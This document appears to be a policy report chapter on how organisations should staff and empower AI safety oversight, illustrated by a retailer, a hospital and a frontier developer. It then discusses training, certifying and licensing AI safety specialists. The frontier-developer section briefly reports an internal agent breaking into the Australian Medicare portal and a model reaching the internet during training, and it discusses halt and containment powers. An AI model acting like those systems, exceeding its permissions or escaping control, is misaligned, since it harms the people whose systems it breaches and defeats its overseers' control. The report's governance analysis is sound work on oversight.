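A legal duty sometimes settles the matter. When the postponed EU rules on high-risk AI apply, for example, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers will need competent people to oversee the system, even if it bought the software. For everything else, an organisation can ask four questions:

1. Severity: what is the worst harm that could plausibly result, including when the system works as intended?
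2. Reversibility: could the organisation notice the harm and undo it?
3. Autonomy: does the system act before a person could realistically stop it?
4. Number exposed: how many people could one fault affect before anyone noticed?

The severity of the worst outcome sets the starting level of safety staffing and authority. If the worst outcome is wasted time or a little money, a named employee with other duties is enough to look after safety. If someone could die, suffer a serious injury or lose their livelihood, the organisation needs a trained specialist outside the team that runs the system. If a single failure could kill many people or do comparable damage, it needs a full safety department, outside assessors and a binding power to stop the system.

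The other answers can raise the starting level only if the harm is irreversible. In that case, the organisation should go up one level if the system acts before anyone could stop it, or if one fault could seriously harm many people, say a thousand, before anyone noticed.

ISO 26262 grades hazards in cars in a similar way, by how badly someone could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The thresholds in this procedure are untested judgements, but it avoids multiplying scores, a step that causes trouble in FMEA. An organisation should repeat the procedure whenever the system gets a new use or new permissions. If it can't afford the level it needs, it can share a specialist with others or choose a less risky use.

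| | Retailer's recommender | Hospital's brain-bleed program | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Light | Trained specialist | Full |
| Duties | List products the software must not promote; review complaints | Hazard analysis, safety case, alarms, updates and the supplier's evidence | The same for training, internal use and release, plus containment and halt systems |
| Reporting line | Usual product manager | Medical director | Chief executive, with direct access to a board committee |
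| Independence | A colleague from another team reviews the list | Separate from radiology and purchasing | Separate department, plus outside assessors |
| Power to stop | Staff on call can switch to a plain list of bestsellers | Any radiologist can switch it off; the specialist can block an update | Staff on call can halt a run; the head of safety can block training, internal use or release |

### The retailer

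A poor recommendation does a shopper little harm, and most shoppers can return what they bought. Recommendation software acts by itself and may reach millions of people, but it doesn't need a higher level of specialist oversight while the harm is small and reversible. A product manager can be responsible for it, with site reliability engineers handling outages.

The exceptions are products that are dangerous for some customers or in some combinations, such as medicines and certain chemicals. The manager should either keep these out of the recommender or answer the questions again for these products alone. The answers would also change if the retailer turned the recommender into an agent that spends customers' money without asking them.

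### The hospital

A missed bleed can kill, so the hospital starts at the level of a trained specialist. The harm is irreversible, and the program reorders the queue without human approval. But the hospital stays at that level because, as long as the cap works, a radiologist still reads every scan within an hour, and a fall in the catch rate would add only a few missed bleeds a month. If the hospital dropped the cap, or let the program clear scans that no radiologist would read, it would move up to the full arrangement, which few hospitals could afford for one piece of software.

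The work needs clinical judgement and an understanding of test data, and few people have both. An English hospital already has to appoint a clinical safety officer, who could work with a part-time safety engineer. One program doesn't justify a full-time post, so several hospitals could share the engineer.

The reporting line matters because the cap on waiting times depends on staffing. A specialist who reported to the head of radiology might have to tell their own manager to pay for more night shifts. A medical director can weigh that cost against others in the hospital. The director should also be able to overrule the specialist, since the hospital's management accepts the remaining risk, but only in writing and with reasons.

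### The frontier developer

The severity of the possible harm is enough reason for a frontier developer to adopt the full arrangement, at least for models that could help someone cause mass deaths or that could escape its control. The head of safety should be able to stop a model at every stage, not just before public release. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was internal, and the model that reached the internet in September was still in training. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases internally".

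Staff on call need to be able to halt a run without asking permission, because an agent can do a lot of damage while they look for a manager. A mistaken halt usually wastes some computing time. More people should have to approve a restart, including someone from the safety department who did not work on the run.

Only the board committee should be able to overrule the head of safety, and it should do so in writing, with a copy to the outside assessors. The committee, rather than the chief executive, should also appoint the head of safety, set their pay and approve any dismissal. Pay is a particular problem in this industry. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness offered equity, for example, and a head of safety who receives equity may become richer by approving a release. A fixed salary would remove that incentive, though it might have to be very high to attract good candidates.

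None of this would stop a company whose whole board was determined to go ahead. Directors can rewrite the committee's powers or replace its members, and no regulator has to approve most frontier models before release. The arrangement would still slow an override and leave a record of it. Each year the committee should ask for a list of every run and release that the head of safety delayed, and every objection that managers persuaded them to drop.

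## Training, certifying and licensing the specialists

A hospital hiring a safety engineer for its machine learning systems will struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, because no standard degree covers the whole job, certificates vary widely, and nobody needs a licence to do the work. Britain is trying to build a profession gradually, starting with a voluntary code of ethics. An American law professor would go much further and allow only licensed engineers to build commercial AI.

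### What the specialist has to know

The work draws on six subjects. The table gives a question about the brain-bleed program for each.

| Subject | A question the specialist should be able to answer | Who usually teaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How could a patient come to harm while the program works as intended? | Safety engineering courses |
| Statistics of rare events | How many bleeds must a test include before a clean result means much? | Courses in reliability engineering and medical statistics |
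| Machine learning | Could some of the test scans have been in the training data? | Computer science departments |
| Human factors | What will a tired radiologist do with the unflagged scans? | Psychology and ergonomics departments |
| The field of use | How long can a patient with a small bleed safely wait? | Medical schools and clinical practice |
| The law | Does this update need new clearance, and who must hear about an injury? | Law schools and compliance courses |

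The specialist has to know enough about each of the six to recognize when to ask someone else, but doesn't have to master them all. For example, a neurosurgeon can tell the safety engineer that small bleeds sometimes grow, but only if the engineer thinks to ask.

Universities mostly teach machine learning and systems safety in separate departments. In Finding 5-7, the National Academies committee called for graduate courses that combine the two with security and human-machine cooperation. It saw courses on safe autonomy and trustworthy AI starting to appear in the United States, but wanted computer science departments to teach safety engineering more widely and regulators to learn more about the subject.

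For now, employers do much of the training. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), drawing on research with the Alan Turing Institute, reports that assurance firms mostly train their AI auditors in house because outside courses are expensive and few are practical. Auditors who test systems need deep technical knowledge, while those who examine how an organisation manages its AI need stronger leadership and strategy skills. Both need to understand the risks, the rules and the sector they work in.

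Several bodies already sell relevant certificates. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers one in AI governance, and BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, offers one in building AI ethically. Internal auditors can take a course on auditing AI. The UK government found the quality of such certificates hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. Judging by their titles, most are also closer to the last row of the table than to the first two.

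A hospital could learn more by testing candidates itself, for example by giving each a short hazard analysis with a few planted mistakes and seeing which mistakes they find.

### Certificates, registration and licences

The credentials people can hold differ mainly in what happens when the holder does bad work.

| Credential | What it shows | Who can take it away | Can someone work without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
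| Training certificate | The holder finished a course or passed an exam on a certain date | Usually nobody, though some expire | Yes |
| Professional registration | A professional body has checked the holder's skills and experience, and the holder has agreed to its code of conduct | The professional body | Usually, unless an employer or a law demands it |
| Legal licence | The state permits the holder to do the work | A licensing board or a court | No |

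People use "certified", "licensed" and "registered" loosely. Dentists in Britain are "registered", but they can't practise without registration, so it works like a licence. A "certified" professional may have taken a two-day course or passed a hard exam after years of experience. An employer should therefore ask who would investigate a complaint against the holder, because if nobody would, the credential is a training certificate, whatever it is called.

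No credential guarantees that a particular judgement is right. The two engineers responsible for the Hyatt Regency walkways, which collapsed in 1981, were licensed. A credential may also cover the wrong subject. For example, a clinical safety officer's registration doesn't show that they understand test data.

### Britain's roadmap

The roadmap, published in September 2025, is the British government's plan for improving AI assurance, in which people and firms evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy and report the results. The government counted 524 companies in this market, employing about 12,500 people and adding about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, so many of the 524 are probably foreign or do assurance as a sideline.

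The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance work. Certifiers could approve the processes that assurance firms use, such as a method for detecting bias. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) could accredit the firms. A professional body could certify or register the individuals who do the work.

The government thought it was too early to rely on certifying assurance processes or accrediting assurance firms, mainly because both depend on technical standards that are new or missing. Certifying processes can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms decide against it because of the cost. Assurance firms also combine their processes differently for each client, and best practice keeps changing, so a certificate could suggest that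 experts agree when they don't. The variety among firms also makes it hard to write one set of accreditation requirements.

The government therefore chose to develop a profession. Assurance firms were struggling to find suitable staff, and recognised qualifications would help them hire people and reassure clients. But the government thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. The field was new, its boundaries with data science, cybersecurity and privacy were unclear, and much of the necessary training did not exist.

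This reasoning is slightly inconsistent, because examiners who certify people need to know what good practice is, just as those who certify processes do. The choice makes sense mainly because a profession can begin with rules that need less technical agreement, such as a duty to declare conflicts of interest, and add exams later. The government suggested starting certification with AI auditing, which is more mature than the rest of the field.

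### The consortium

In June 2026 the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do the groundwork. BCS leads it for an initial year. The other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society.

BCS lists what the consortium should produce in that year:

- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires
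- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering people who agree to it
- a list of the information that assurance firms need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' schemes
- recommendations on how assurance could become a recognised profession

None of these seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, scheduled a review event in London for 28 September. The event programme, *One year on* (2026), described work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements as under way. The organisers planned to compare the emerging framework with practitioners' experience and to discuss what a credible route to certification would involve.

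The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which convened the consortium, may not exist by the time the consortium finishes its work. In July a new prime minister decided to abolish the department and divide its work among others (UK government, 2026). Penketh, head of policy development at BCS, reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, will remain responsible for AI and attend cabinet. That should help, but a voluntary scheme can easily stall if no department is clearly responsible for it.

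A register would probably be popular. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults, 85 percent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join one (Engineering Council, 2025, *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report*). In a BCS survey of its own members, four in five wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). But BCS has an interest in the subject because it registers IT professionals itself, and respondents could agree without committing to anything. Neither survey is evidence that a register would make AI safer.

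### The example of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is probably the closest precedent, since it is also a fairly young technical field that overlaps with several others. It professionalised mostly through voluntary certificates, which some large employers later made compulsory. The best known, the CISSP, dates from 1994 and requires an exam, about five years' experience and agreement to a code of ethics. In the mid-2000s the US Defense Department began to require approved certificates for many security jobs.

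Britain created its Cyber Security Council in 2021. The council sets a common standard of competence and commitment and recognises separate specialisms within the profession, which the UK government says helps employers judge what makes a good professional. The council was created 27 years after the first CISSP certification, and most people in cybersecurity still don't need a licence.

AI assurance could move faster if a large buyer did what the Defense Department did. For example, the English health service could require a registered assessor to examine any diagnostic software its hospitals buy. BCS has proposed a broader rule that would make registration a condition of every public-sector technology job, including contractors' jobs. The narrower rule seems a better start, because the health service could compare the assessors' findings with what later went wrong.

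### Outside assessors and in-house engineers

The British plan is mainly for firms that check other people's systems. One of the consortium's tasks is to consider how internal assurance staff should fit in.

Outside assessors and in-house engineers do different jobs. An outside assessor has to judge an unfamiliar system quickly, often without all the information they want. An engineer inside a developer or hospital knows the system well and can change it, for instance by adding a timer to a queue, but depends on the organisation for a salary. A code of ethics can require outside assessors to have no stake in the result, but it can't sensibly require that of employees. It would be more useful to state what employees should do when a manager overrules them.

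If the new profession includes only outside assessors, it will leave out the engineers who train the models and many of the people who analyse hazards, write safety cases and monitor systems in service.

### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

The American proposal, *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), argues that the law should require people who build AI to hold licences, as it does for doctors and lawyers. Sharma (2025) developed the idea in a long law review article.

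One of her examples is the software that developers rushed out to diagnose Covid-19 and predict patient outcomes. They produced hundreds of these tools within months, and some hospitals used them on patients. A review of 62 models for reading chest scans found none fit for clinical use, and many of the tools contained basic errors in training or testing. The example supports her case well because an exam can test whether someone knows how to avoid such errors.

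Under the proposal, AI engineers would take accredited degrees with compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would license them and write detailed technical standards. Anyone could report an engineer to the board, which could fine the engineer or suspend or revoke their licence. An injured person could also sue the engineer for malpractice. Whoever gave final approval to a product would be responsible for all the work behind it, from choosing the data to trying to break the finished system.

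Sharma expects engineers to benefit too, because a licence would protect them from their employers. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make the care negligent. An engineer could likewise refuse to skip a safety test by pointing out that skipping it would be malpractice. Employers would probably pay for the engineers' insurance, which would give managers another reason not to ask them to skip tests.

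As with a civil engineer's seal, the protection depends on whether the law requires the signature. If it doesn't, the company can give the job to a colleague.

### The software engineering exam

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. From 2007, several engineering organisations and the Texas licensing board worked on a national exam, which candidates could first take in April 2013. Twelve people took it and six passed, according to *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (Laplante, 2014). Laplante chaired the committee that wrote the exam.

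Numbers stayed low. In its first five sittings the exam attracted 81 candidates, or about 16 a year. The body that runs US engineering exams, NCEES, reviews any exam with fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It did so in January 2018 and decided to end the software exam after April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) compares the number of first-time candidates for several exams that candidates can take once a year:

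| Exam | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

One reason was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam covering subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Collins, who sits on an engineering association's licensing committee, writes that many competent software engineers' backgrounds don't prepare them for it.

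The more important reason was probably that hardly anyone needed the licence. Laplante wrote in 2014 that 40 states required certain software engineers to hold one. But the rule applied to people who offered their services directly to the public and worked on systems that could endanger the public, and most software engineers work for companies. Tim Miller, who directed exam services at NCEES, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to take an exam if the state boards aren't regulating the profession.

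The exam's failure is weak evidence against Sharma's proposal, because her licence would be compulsory for company employees. But it suggests that few people would seek a voluntary licence, which should worry the British consortium unless employers or buyers start asking for registration.

Licensing AI engineers at large companies would require a large change in the law. Their closest counterparts, electrical engineers at large companies, usually have no licence because of the exemption for industry. In 2001, only about 10 percent of American electrical engineers held a licence, compared with about 40 percent of civil engineers, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002). Sharma, however, describes licensing as a familiar system that already covers every other kind of engineering, "from civil to electrical".

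### Is there enough settled practice to examine?

Knight and Leveson led a task force on licensing for the Association for Computing Machinery, an American society for computer scientists. The task force unanimously concluded that licensing engineers of safety-critical software under the existing system would be neither practical nor effective. One reason was that experts had not agreed on a body of knowledge to test. Another was that examiners used only multiple-choice questions, because candidates had challenged subjective marking in court. Examiners also took about three years to update an exam, and an exam on language models written three years ago would now be badly out of date.

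Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing why they work, and that no profession has complete standards. Standards can still set a minimum and forbid the worst practices. This argument is convincing for conventional machine learning. An examiner could fairly ask how to keep test scans out of the training data, or why a 99 percent catch rate at one hospital may not hold at another. But nobody could write a fair question on how to prove that a frontier model isn't deceiving its testers, because there is no agreed answer.

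Courts have refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers, partly because software engineering isn't a licensed profession, so licensing could allow such claims. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would then decide what counts as good engineering. Sharma answers that courts judge professionals by the accepted practice of their field, as other experts describe it, a standard that would protect careful engineers from uninformed juries.

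Judging engineers by accepted practice could protect careless ones. If every developer released models on weak evidence, that would be accepted practice, and an engineer who did the same would have met the standard. The licensing board could prevent this by writing stricter rules, but only if its members were willing to condemn what most of their colleagues were doing.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) proposes starting with strict liability, which makes the liable party pay for harm even if they were careful. He would add a professional standard later, for matters that need judgement and on which experts still disagree. Strict liability suits a field with little settled practice because a court doesn't have to decide what a good engineer would have done. Unlike a licence, it gives an individual engineer no power to refuse.

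### Who would need a licence?

A licensing law has to define who counts as building AI. Sharma would certainly include people who train models, but is unsure about those who compile the data or test the models. She would leave the definition to the licensing board. She would also exempt academic research and open-source work, because licences are traditionally for people who sell their expertise to the public.

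A licensing law limited to commercial products would fit frontier models poorly. It might not have covered the OpenAI model that reached the internet during training or the internal agent that broke into the Medicare portal. It could also exclude the hospital manager who removes the cap on waiting times, although that decision could harm more patients than a poor choice of training data.

It would be simpler to license only the person who signs off on the work, as in American construction. A law could require a licensed safety engineer to sign the safety case for certain systems wherever they are used, including inside the company that developed them. Most programmers would need no licence, and far fewer people would have to take the exam. The developer would still need to employ enough licensed engineers that one resignation couldn't hold up all its work.

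### Incumbents and borders

Economists often object that licensing keeps competitors out and raises prices. Sharma accepts that some licences are hard to justify, and cites the finding that American cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. She would limit the problem by giving half the board's seats to people who don't practise AI engineering and by having competition authorities monitor the board. She also argues that licensing people is better for competition than licensing companies, because engineers can leave with their licences and start rival firms.

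The argument about rival firms is only partly convincing. A new firm would have to insure its own engineers, and Knight and Leveson mention premiums of up to $50,000 a year in some professions. A large developer could easily absorb that cost, but it would be a burden for a company with five engineers. Licensing only the engineers who sign off on the work would reduce the cost for everyone.

Boards may also be too lenient with members of their own profession. Sharma reports that state medical boards lack the staff to monitor doctors properly, and that the public often finds their discipline slow and secretive. She proposes generous funding and a separate agency to enforce the standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting.

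Licensing across borders is a harder problem. American engineers generally need a licence in each state where they practise, which would be impractical for software used in all 50. A federal licence would solve this within the United States, but a British hospital may use a model trained in California or China, and Britain can't license everyone who worked on it. Britain could instead require a person licensed there to sign for any high-risk system in use in the country. That person would need access to the foreign developer's safety evidence, and Britain would have to ban the system's use if the developer refused to provide it.

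### Does licensing improve safety?

There is no good evidence on whether licensing makes software safer. Texas has licensed software engineers for more than 25 years, but so few people have taken part that any effect would be hard to measure.

Evidence from other occupations on whether licensing improves outcomes is mixed. In 2000 Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that new US Air Force recruits from states with strict rules for licensing dentists did not have healthier teeth than recruits from states with lax rules, although dentists in the strict states charged more. In 2020 Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent.

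These results are compatible. Dentists in every state already had years of training, so stricter rules could add little. Many midwives had no formal training, and basic knowledge, such as the need for clean hands, could save lives. Machine learning may be more like midwifery, since the Covid-19 tools had elementary mistakes. But the midwives' examiners knew what good practice was, and good practice for the most capable AI models is not yet known.

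The British consortium could gather better evidence at fairly low cost before registration becomes compulsory. It could use the planted-error experiment suggested for safety cases to compare registered assessors with unregistered ones of similar experience. If the registered assessors do no better, the consortium should change its requirements for registration before asking the government to put registration into law.
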